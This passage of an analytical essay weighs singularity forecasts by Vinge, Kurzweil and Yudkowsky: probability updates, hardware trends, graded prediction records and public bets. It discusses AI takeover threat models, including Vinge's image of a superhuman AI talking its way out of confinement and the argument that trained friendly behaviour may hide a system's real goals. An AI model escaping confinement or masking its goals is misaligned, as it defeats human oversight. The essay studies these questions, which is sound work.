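Vinge never put a probability on "surprised", but assuming one shows how evidence affects his forecast. Suppose the word means a 10% chance that the event comes before 2005 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2030 or never. Spreading the remaining 80% evenly over the 26 years from 2005 to 2030 gives about 3.1 percentage points a year.

If the event has not happened by the end of 2026, 22 of the 26 years in the window will have passed. The remaining four years had 12.3 percentage points of the original probability, and "late or never" had 10. All other outcomes will have been ruled out, so the chance that the event still happens within the window will be 12.3 out of 22.3, or about 55%.

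| No event by the end of | Chance that it falls within the window |
|---|---|
| 1993 forecast, before any waiting | 80% |
| 2004 | 89% |
| 2015 | 82% |
| 2020 | 75% |
| 2026 | 55% |
| 2028 | 38% |
| 2029 | 24% |
| 2030 | 0% |

The chance that Vinge's forecast is right rises at first, because reaching the end of 2004 without a singularity rules out an early one. If none follows, the chance falls slowly for over a decade and then quickly as 2030 approaches. A believer using these numbers could honestly say in 2015 that nothing had gone wrong yet, but not at the end of 2029.

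The result depends a good deal on what "surprised" means and on how the probability is spread across the window. The figure for the end of 2026 is 73% if "surprised" means 5% at each end, and 32% if it means 20%. With the original 10% at each end, the figure is 69% if the probability rises in equal yearly steps instead of being spread evenly, so that 2030 is 26 times as likely as 2005.

One can also compare Vinge with a sceptic who gave the event only a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2026. If it does not happen by then, the evidence would favour the sceptic by roughly 4.3 to 1, because the sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 95% and Vinge, on the original assumptions, gave it about 22%. For a sceptic who gave 5% for the whole period to the end of 2030, the ratio would be 9.5 to 1 if the event had not happened by that date, which is substantial but not overwhelming.

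The reasoning so far is based only on the passage of time. Recent progress in AI and the dates that groups of forecasters now give are also evidence, and someone who finds either persuasive could reasonably hold a figure well above 55%.

### An event people cannot prevent but might shape

Vinge accepted the first two of Floridi's commitments without much hesitation. His position on the third, the duty to act, is less clear. He wrote that the singularity will happen if it can, because every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a government that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also did not think people could keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner. In that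 time, the prisoner would surely think of some helpful advice that led to an escape. He thought building strict rules into the machine would fail for the same reason as a ban, since the rules would make it less capable and competitors would prefer the unrestricted version.

Yet he also wrote that "we are the initiators", and that people can set the initial conditions, much as a small push can start an avalanche. This does not outright contradict his argument against bans, because how the singularity happens may be open even if whether it happens is settled. But that argument rules out more than he wanted. If competition defeats any restriction that puts its user at a disadvantage, it also defeats any safer design that is slower or weaker, which leaves only the measures that competitors can adopt without falling behind.

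Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, favoured "intelligence amplification", or using computers to make people more intelligent. Thousands of researchers were already working on this for their own reasons, so nobody had to give anything up. It might not slow the transition, but it could let humans keep up with events for longer. A friend objected that millions of years of violent evolution had shaped the human mind, and that a machine designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge took the objection seriously and proposed encouraging public research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits as widely as possible.

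It is also hard to know which actions would help. Vinge told Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, that the consequences of superhuman intelligence are "essentially unknowable", but that the run-up to it is not. People can therefore take some action, such as trying to avoid an arms race, without knowing what a superhuman mind would do.

Vinge eventually made the duty depend on the speed of the transition. In his notes of 2003, a "hard takeoff" takes a few hundred hours and leaves almost no time for planning, while a "soft takeoff" takes decades, perhaps more than a century, and allows for thought and experiment. A transition that lasts a century can't begin and end between 2005 and 2030, and Vinge never said whether his forecast refers to the beginning or the end, though in his 2005 talk he allowed that people might argue about both. The 2030 date is therefore least useful as a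 test of a soft takeoff, which would give people the most chance to act.

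## Ray Kurzweil's dates: 2029 and 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil built early systems for recognising print and speech and later became a director of engineering at Google. Vinge took his hardware trend from workshop participants, but Kurzweil plotted the trend himself and derived two dates from it. He expects a machine to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to follow in 2045.

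Kurzweil has stood by both dates. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes him as calling 2029 "the consistent date I've predicted", and he still gives 2045 in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the dates from his 2005 book on the singularity and updates the evidence, which now includes large language models. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045. The Maes-Garreau law is the conjecture that forecasters date the major event they predict just within their own expected lifetimes. His 2045 forecast fits it only if we accept his expectation of a long life.

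Kurzweil's dates are more settled than the events he predicts for them. He sometimes says that an AI will pass a "valid Turing test" by 2029, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical essay, quotes him as saying that by then an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". The second claim is far stronger because it includes physical work such as plumbing, while the test requires only typed conversation.

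### How a price trend becomes a date

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, supplies better tools for building the next, so progress speeds up. He derived his dates from computing, where he could measure this. He took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The formula he fitted to these machines is:

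calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

He then estimated a brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. He multiplied that by ten billion people to estimate the computing power of the whole human race. He got the dates by working out when the formula reaches these levels.

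| What Kurzweil expected | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 2023 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2 × 10^21 | 2037 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2 × 10^26 | 2049 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2 × 10^31 | 2059 |

In each of these years the formula gives about half the required figure, so he rounded by a year or less. He also pointed out that a large error in the brain estimate would move the dates only slightly. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate ten times too low makes the date about three years too early, and one a thousand times too low makes it ten years too early.

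Kurzweil explains the trend with a simple model. Computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the rate of growth rises. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the model has an elasticity of exactly 1 before any extra spending, so it leaves out the diminishing returns that Thorstad stresses.

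Kurzweil's date of 2045 needs a further step, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from his 2005 book. In the early 2030s, he expects $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second and the world to spend about $10^12 a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then together perform at least 10^26 calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all living human brains. Kurzweil does not count this as the singularity, because he thinks it will not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second. The same annual spending would then buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which he does count as the singularity.

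AI Impacts finds it unclear why the disruption should wait for a factor of a billion. That factor might serve as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but the argument contains no reason to choose a billion over a thousand or a million. The pace required to reach it by 2045 is also a problem. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 between 2032 and 2045 takes about 30 doublings, or one about every five months. Kurzweil also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, equivalent to 10^20 for $1,000, which leaves about 20 doublings of eight months each. By his own 2001 formula, there would be about 17 doublings over those years, so 2045 is a little early even from the higher starting figure.

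Some of Kurzweil's hardware forecasts can now be checked. He expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010, and the fastest did so by 2013, using his estimate of the brain's capacity, so that forecast was close. His price forecast for 2023 was much less accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in 2022 for about $1,600, performs roughly 8 × 10^13 calculations per second at standard precision. Per $1,000, that is about 400 times less than he forecast. With the lower-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks, which is nearer to what he had in mind, the gap is about 50 times. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, closing that smaller gap would take just under six years. If it doubled every two years, it would take about eleven.

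That shortfall matters less for 2029 than for 2045. Companies run their largest AI systems on hardware that costs far more than $1,000, so they needn't wait until $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain. But the calculation for 2045 multiplies computing power per dollar by a year's spending, so if computing power per dollar grows more slowly than projected, that date moves later too.

### The step from computing power to intelligence

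Nothing so far shows that a computer as powerful as a brain would be intelligent. Kurzweil accepts this and calls the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". His dates therefore also depend on when someone will write the software, and he has much less to measure for software than for hardware.

Kurzweil thought the most promising method was to copy the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers already had impressive models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He concluded that they would understand all the regions in detail within two decades, that effective software models of human intelligence would exist by the mid-2020s, and that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

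A more detailed picture of the brain doesn't guarantee a proportionate gain in understanding it. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil never measured the progress of software in years or compared it with the progress of hardware. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect the software eventually, but no reason to expect it by 2029. His forecast that neuroscientists would have a detailed account of every brain region by 2025 has also failed.

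Yet powerful AI did arrive in the 2020s, by a different route that Kurzweil had also mentioned. In 2001 he suggested that people could train massively parallel neural networks to understand language and then have them read all the world's literature, and he expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century. Today's language models fit that description fairly well, and he deserves credit for the suggestion. But because AI arrived by this other route, a machine with human-level intelligence in 2029 would support his date without supporting his main argument for it.

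Kurzweil might answer that the law covers more than computers. In his 2005 book, he plots major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, using fifteen lists by different people, and finds that the intervals between them shrink steadily. Using many lists guards against relying on one person's choices, but everyone who compiled them lived in recent times, and people tend to divide recent history more finely.

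Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested the law by imagining slightly different histories. A meteor could have delayed life on Earth by many millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have prevented Europe's Renaissance. If such accidents can shift the dates that much, no general law fixes them. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that the broad law is "best seen as a literary device". The narrower claim about computing passed the same test, because it is hard to imagine a technological civilisation surviving the last fifty years without steep improvement in computers.

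### Turkeys and stacked curves

The narrower claim still has to hold until 2045. Floridi objects that real-world growth tends to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. He borrows the example of turkeys that keep growing at the current rate until they are bigger than the planet. Assuming turkeys weigh 10 kilograms now and double in weight every 50 years, one turkey would outweigh the Earth in a little under 4,000 years.

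Kurzweil had answered this kind of objection in 2001, with rabbits as his example. A species that reaches a new habitat multiplies until it runs out of food and space, and he agreed that any single technology also follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end this way by 2019. But chips were already the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing power, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one levelled off, another took over, and the successive S-curves together made an exponential. He accepted that matter and energy set a final limit, but placed it beyond this century.

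This is a good answer to the turkey example, since turkeys have no successor to take over from them. Four successful handovers are some evidence that computing will have a fifth, but they don't show that it will always have a successor. Exponential growth also depends on how long each technology takes. Suppose each improves computing a thousandfold before it levels off. If each takes 20 years, growth is exponential. If the next takes 40 years and the one after 80, growth slows even though every technology succeeds.

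Kurzweil named the successor he expected, which made his reply easier to test. He thought three-dimensional circuits would replace flat chips in the 2010s, and his favourite candidate was the carbon nanotube. Chipmakers still use silicon. The theory becomes hard to refute if any large improvement can count as the successor. For example, someone could say that the sixth technology is instead graphics processors, which perform thousands of calculations at once.

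Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, objected to the software step instead. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" slows understanding of natural systems such as the brain, even as instruments improve, because the more scientists learn, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain's design must fit into the human genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that much of the brain repeats the same patterns. The genome's size does suggest that the design is finite and fairly compact, but it is weak evidence of how soon anyone will understand that design, because short instructions can be very hard to interpret, particularly when they work only inside a living cell.

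Both men assumed that building a mind requires understanding one. Engineers have trained language models largely without that understanding, so Allen may well have been right about neuroscience but wrong about AI.

### How his earlier predictions scored

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and two of those dates have passed. His *How My Predictions Are Faring* reviews 147 predictions for 2009. Luu's *Futurist predictions* quotes the much-repeated result that 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for an accuracy of 86%. An earlier count credited him with 102 out of 108.

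Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. According to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, 18 people volunteered and nine of them submitted grades. Each graded statements in a random order on a five-point scale, and one person graded all 172. They accepted anything that had come true by 2011, which gave Kurzweil two extra years.

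In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 24 of the 34 participants graded all of them. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

| Grade | Predictions for 2009 (531 assessments) | Predictions for 2019 (3,078 assessments) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
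| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Kurzweil thus scored 42% for 2009 and 24% for 2019 if "weakly true" counts as correct. A separate group on the site Youtopia found 30% of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true, but Armstrong and colleagues trusted that result less because it was not randomised. They thought 42% impressive for predictions as specific as his. They were much less impressed by his assessment of his own record, and advised readers to give more weight to his model than to his judgement.

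Partial credit for lateness cannot explain the difference between 86% and 42%. It adds 12 predictions to Kurzweil's own score, raising it only from 78% to 86%, and Armstrong's graders allowed the same two years. Loose wording probably explains more. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes his predictions as hard to score, and in the comments on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), one reader thought that Kurzweil called something "common" once anyone could buy it, whatever the price. Graders could not assess some statements at all. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, someone asked "What is Kurzweil talking about?" in response to a sentence about employees and their own learning.

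A forecaster's score also depends on how people divide a passage into predictions. If a book contains 60 true, unconnected statements and 40 false ones that come in groups of four, each group resting on a single mistaken idea, it scores 60% when every statement is counted. It scores 60 out of 70, or 86%, when each group is counted as one mistake, and both methods are legitimate. Splitting can also help the forecaster. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long journeys and added that local roads would still be conventional, and one of the graders marked the first statement false and the second true.

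Neither percentage can be compared with what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored, because nobody asked other forecasters in 1999 to predict the same things. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in hardware and tend to come true or fail together, so the 172 statements are much weaker evidence than 172 independent ones would be.

The pattern of Kurzweil's errors is more informative than the totals. The graders agreed unanimously that five of his predictions for 2019 were false, all of them about virtual reality or touch at a distance. One of the best predictions was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases stored their every move. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil expected too much of hardware and biology but did well on software, including speech recognition and translation, though some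 of it arrived late. This record is nearly the reverse of what we would expect from his argument for 2029, which treats hardware as the secure step and software as the doubtful one.

Some readers suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen, but that it will happen about ten years later than he predicts or take twice as long. His predictions for 2029 would then come true in 2039 or, counting from 1999, in 2059. One reader gave these theories probabilities of about 15% and 25%, and so thought it more likely that neither was right.

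### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil accepted a much stricter test of his 2029 prediction. In 2002 he bet against Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, who predicted that by 2029 no computer "will have passed the Turing Test" (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

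The two men set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) and left the details to a committee. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans by text alone, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans.

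In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil published a transcript of his own conversation with it, refused to claim victory, and predicted a long period of dubious claims. He stood to gain money and reputation by accepting the result, so his refusal counts in his favour.

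A far better result came in 2025. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported two randomised experiments, one with undergraduates and one with people recruited online. Each participant chatted by text for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the human. Participants who could not tell the difference would choose the AI as the human about half the time.

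| System | How often participants took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the persona | 21% |

Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person, which satisfies a common reading of Turing's proposal but not the terms of the wager. The conversations lasted five minutes instead of two hours, each participant compared the system with only one human, and the committee was not involved. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won almost a quarter of the time, so five minutes is too short for many people to catch even a weak imitation. In two hours a judge can return to earlier answers, teach the candidate a new game or look for contradictions in its life story.

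Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win his Turing test bet with Mitchell Kapor. The estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 85% in an October 2025 copy of *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test* (Barnett, 2020). The estimate was 60% in a copy of *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a smaller market on Manifold that pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won. Some of the difference may therefore reflect doubt about whether anyone will organise the test, which needs three judges, three human candidates and a full committee.

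A win for Kurzweil would not settle his larger claim for 2029. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes him as equating a valid test with human levels of intelligence, but a system could hold a convincing conversation for two hours and still fail at a month's work. A loss would be more informative, because if no machine can pass in conversation, where AI has been strongest, then no machine can do everything a human can.

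### Benefit, danger and control

Kurzweil fully accepts the first of Floridi's commitments, that superintelligence is near, but only partly accepts the second, that it threatens humanity. He recalled that organisers often paired him, as the optimist, with the computer scientist Bill Joy, as the pessimist. Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil opposed this, but usually ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the dangers were a century away.

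His optimism depends on humans merging with machines. He expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to extend human thought, so that machine intelligence grows inside people and our civilisation remains human. If this happens, there will be no separate race of machines to dominate anyone. The merger also explains why he later described 2045 as the year when we "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". This claim is harder to test than the version in the 2005 book because effective intelligence has no unit, whereas one can add up the computing power sold in a year.

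Kurzweil promises people who do not want to merge with machines that the superhuman intelligences will appear to be "our devoted servants". In one of the book's invented dialogues, a character fears that unenhanced humans will share the rainforest's fate. The reply is that the biosphere is less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so preserving it would take very few resources. This shows that a superintelligence could easily be kind, but not that it would want to be. Kurzweil expects it to revere its biological heritage, but the dialogue offers little support for this beyond a future machine saying that it does.

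In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", and BBC Science Focus quotes him as describing 2045 as the point where "we no longer have control of AI". In his 2005 book he also warns that the singularity will increase people's power to act on their destructive inclinations. The book's chapter on the dangers includes sections on defensive technologies and on protection from "unfriendly" AI. So he accepts a duty to build defences while the technology advances, but rejects any general halt.

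## Eliezer Yudkowsky: confidence about the outcome without a date

Kurzweil has kept the same dates for more than twenty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky also started with dates, and at 20 he founded an institute to bring about the singularity. He now refuses to name a year, but he is close to certain that superintelligence will kill everyone if anyone builds it with methods like today's.

### The dates he gave from 1996 to 2001

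In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to a mailing list when he was 17. He offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible. In the essay, he imagines AI researchers who run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. This is the explosive case in the table on Good's argument, and it works only if every doubling requires the same amount of research.

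In January 2001 a correspondent, Jim Fehlinger, recalled that Yudkowsky had first predicted the singularity for 2035, then for 2025, and was now predicting 2008. Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 seemed so "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date that Fehlinger could rely on it. He gave several reasons for the change. He thought he had worked out how to build the machine himself on a network of ordinary computers, and nanotechnology had advanced faster than he expected. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude, because he thought the brain uses so many neurons mainly to make up for their slowness. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that cut brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years, about the same as the move from 2025 to 2008.

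Some of his other dates were hopes or targets. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, set out a "hoped-for timeline" in which the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, would announce in July 2007 that it was testing an AI. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, gave 2010 as a target, "assuming we get started soon". His reply to Fehlinger, however, was a forecast; he was nearly certain of it, and it was wrong.

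Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology explains why he was in a hurry to build AI. In *The Plan to Singularity* he predicted that machines able to build things atom by atom would quickly lead to a war that might destroy all life on Earth. He estimated that, at the current rate of progress, they had a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2012, then said that recent news had moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI to take until 2020 at the same rate, so he thought someone had to speed it up. As of October 2026, nobody has built the machines he feared. If he meant to leave a 2.5% chance for dates after 2020, a sceptic who left 50% gave 20 times as much probability to what happened.

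Yudkowsky's projection of the future without intervention ended in destruction by nanotechnological weapons, so he had already made a dated prediction of doom. The missed date counts against his sense of timing, but it doesn't show whether such weapons would have led to war, because nobody built them.

### From building the singularity to banning it

Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the Singularity Institute in 2000, when its purpose was to accelerate AI. Yudkowsky had written a plan for it in which he expected governments to interfere. He wanted supporters to be ready to oppose or evade any regulation of AI development, and he mentioned moving the project to Australia or even China. The same institute now campaigns for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

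Yudkowsky changed his view of the danger mainly because he changed his mind about machines' goals. He had believed that superintelligent machines would be super-ethical, which made haste seem safe. He later concluded that a mind can be extremely intelligent and want almost anything. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan suggested to him that superintelligent beings would see that violence is stupid. Yudkowsky thought this naive. In his view, a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible makes no error of reasoning when it turns people into paperclips, because it is working out how to make the most paperclips, not what humans would call the right thing to do. He also expected many possible superintelligences to want matter and energy, including the matter in people, whatever their final goals.

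He has set these premises out so that critics can attack them one at a time. When the economist Bryan Caplan called the danger fanciful, Yudkowsky asked him which of several numbered statements he denied. The first in Caplan's reprint was the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that intelligence can serve any compact goal.

Yudkowsky's belief in the danger did not at first make him want to stop AI development. In 2011 the Singularity Institute described its purpose as ensuring that the effects of advanced machine intelligence are "beneficial for society", and it hoped to do this through research. It sold its name in 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the next year. In his 2016 interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky said he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings. Asked what he would do as king of the world, he imagined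 gathering well-paid researchers on an island to work on AI without publishing. He did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

By 2023 MIRI had lost confidence that research would succeed in time, and in January 2024 it announced that it had turned to policy and public communication. If nobody can find a safe design before someone builds the machine, the remaining option is to get more time. A ban may also have become easier to enforce than it looked in 2016, since the leading systems now need enormous data centres, harder to hide than ordinary computers. MIRI's demand still goes well beyond the slower pace that some AI company leaders called for in 2026.

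Yudkowsky has held the third of Floridi's three commitments throughout, but in 2000 he thought the duty was to hurry, and he now thinks it is to stop.

### Why he stopped giving dates

Yudkowsky's best-known argument against waiting for a date is his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It starts with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but groups of three reported it only 38% of the time, apparently because each student saw the others staying calm. Yudkowsky attributed this to fear of looking foolish, and argued that a fire alarm works less by giving information than by making it socially acceptable to leave. He argued that nothing will do this for AGI, and that until the end, respectable people will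 be able to say it is decades away. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his warning that people who wait for such a signal will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

He also thinks the date is unknowable for a technical reason. The threshold that matters to him is AI software becoming capable of strong self-improvement. He told Horgan that nobody has a graph of progress towards that threshold or knows where it lies, so nobody can know whether it is near or far. He added that this ignorance implies a wide range of dates rather than confidence in a distant one.

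Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, criticised forecasts that estimate the brain's computing power and then work out when computers will match it, which is how Moravec and Kurzweil got their dates. He parodied them by arguing that the brain runs on 20 watts, so AGI should arrive when computers use 20 watts. An AI need not use computing power the way a brain does, so knowing when computers will match the brain's power tells us little about when AGI will arrive. The criticism seems right, and it also applies to his own forecast of 2001, which he had moved partly by lowering his estimate of the brain's computing power.

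In the same essay he called naming particular years harmful, but conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050", which is a dated belief, though a loose one.

A belief that names no year can still be tested. Suppose a believer thinks that superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already, and a sceptic puts the chance at 0.5%. Until it arrives, the believer will always give even odds of its arrival within about 13 and a half years. That means 2013 if they are asked in 2000 and 2033 if they are asked in 2020, so the date moves although the believer has not changed their mind. Yet ten years without superintelligence favour the sceptic by about 1.6 to 1, and thirty years by about 4 to 1. This calculation requires a yearly probability, which Yudkowsky has not supplied.

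### Ice cubes and chess

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path and the timing are not. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can say where each molecule will go. Someone who plays chess against a much stronger program can safely predict that they will lose, but they can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could would play equally well.

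Both examples show that people can be ignorant of the details and still confident about the result. They do much less to show that this particular result is predictable. People are sure the ice will melt because physicists have a well-tested theory of heat and everyone has watched ice melt. They are sure the chess program will win because it has beaten thousands of strong players. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's goals develop, and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

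The chess example also depends on the point in dispute, which is whether a superintelligence would be our opponent. A chess program is designed to beat you, but whether a superintelligence would work against us depends on what it wants. If it wants something that conflicts with human survival, the comparison is quite strong, because its greater ability is then a reason to expect it to win, even if nobody can predict its moves.

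Earthquakes are a better analogy than the ice cube for Yudkowsky's view of timing, because anyone with a thermometer can estimate how long the ice will take to melt. Seismologists expect a large earthquake on an active fault sooner or later but can't name the year. They do publish the chance of one within the next thirty years, which city planners can use.

The fire alarm comparison has a similar gap. The experiment tested how students reacted to smoke that was really in the room, whereas many people who doubt that AGI is near dispute whether there is any smoke. Yudkowsky supported his case with inventors who misjudged their own work. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he flew. These cases show that a technology can surprise experts by arriving early. Experts have also expected technologies too soon, as with fusion power and self-driving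 cars, two examples raised by a reader of one of Yudkowsky's critics.

### The wager with Bryan Caplan

Yudkowsky has made one commitment with an exact date, a bet with Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if non-aligned AI has not ended the world before midnight GMT on 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid in advance because he could not pay after the end of the world.

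The terms leave little room for argument. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface, even if AI has taken over. He also wins if a human deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world, but not if someone builds an AI, releases it and is wrong about what it will do. The terms also pass the debt to heirs.

The stakes alone don't show how likely Yudkowsky thinks extinction by 2030 is. Judged purely as a way to make money, the deal is worth taking for him if he thinks extinction is likely enough, and how likely it must be depends on what else he could earn with the $100.

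| Return he could earn above inflation | Chance of extinction by 2030 at which he breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% a year | 50% |
| 2% a year | 35% |
| 4% a year | 17% |
| 5.5% a year | 0% |

Caplan saw it the same way and called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner said that without the publicity it was just a loan.

Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan had never lost a public bet, so Yudkowsky had the idea of using Caplan's luck, and his own lack of it, to save the world. He said that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", though he admitted that people might draw conclusions from the fact that survival until 2030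 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

If people are still here in 2030, that will be weak evidence against him. Even if he had meant a 35% chance of extinction by then, survival would be only about 1.5 times as likely if extinction were impossible as it would be on his estimate.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), a second pessimist, Greg Colburn, accepts the same terms, receiving $250 now and repaying $500 in 2030. Because he has the money for less than four years, he is borrowing at a rate of at least about 19% a year above inflation. If he could earn 2% elsewhere, he would break even only if the chance of extinction were at least 46%. Caplan complains that he has never met a doomer who borrows heavily to enjoy the final years. Heavy borrowing would be a fair test of someone certain that the world will end by 2030, but someone who puts the chance at 30% has,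 by their own estimate, a 70% chance of having to repay the debt.

A reader of the 2017 post said that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a non-aligned superintelligence and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept this bet only if he thought that outcome had less than a 1% chance. The bet is more informative than Caplan's because it concerns only the danger, while Caplan's also depends on the date. However, the reader cannot win until a superintelligence exists.

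### The charge that nobody can test the view in time

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about the whole position. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so a halt to AI development would hurt their business. This conflict of interest is relevant, but it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that predicts something about today's systems, not for an actual unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory that predicts only what future superintelligences will do "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and the systems rarely do anything like plot to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that friendly talk is poor evidence, because companies train the systems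 to produce it. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since the coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone.

The cookie example works because people have long experience with colleagues, and very few people have been poisoned by a colleague. It supports trusting today's AI systems in the kinds of situations where people already use them. It gives much less reason to trust a system that could overpower everyone, because neither side has any experience with such a system.

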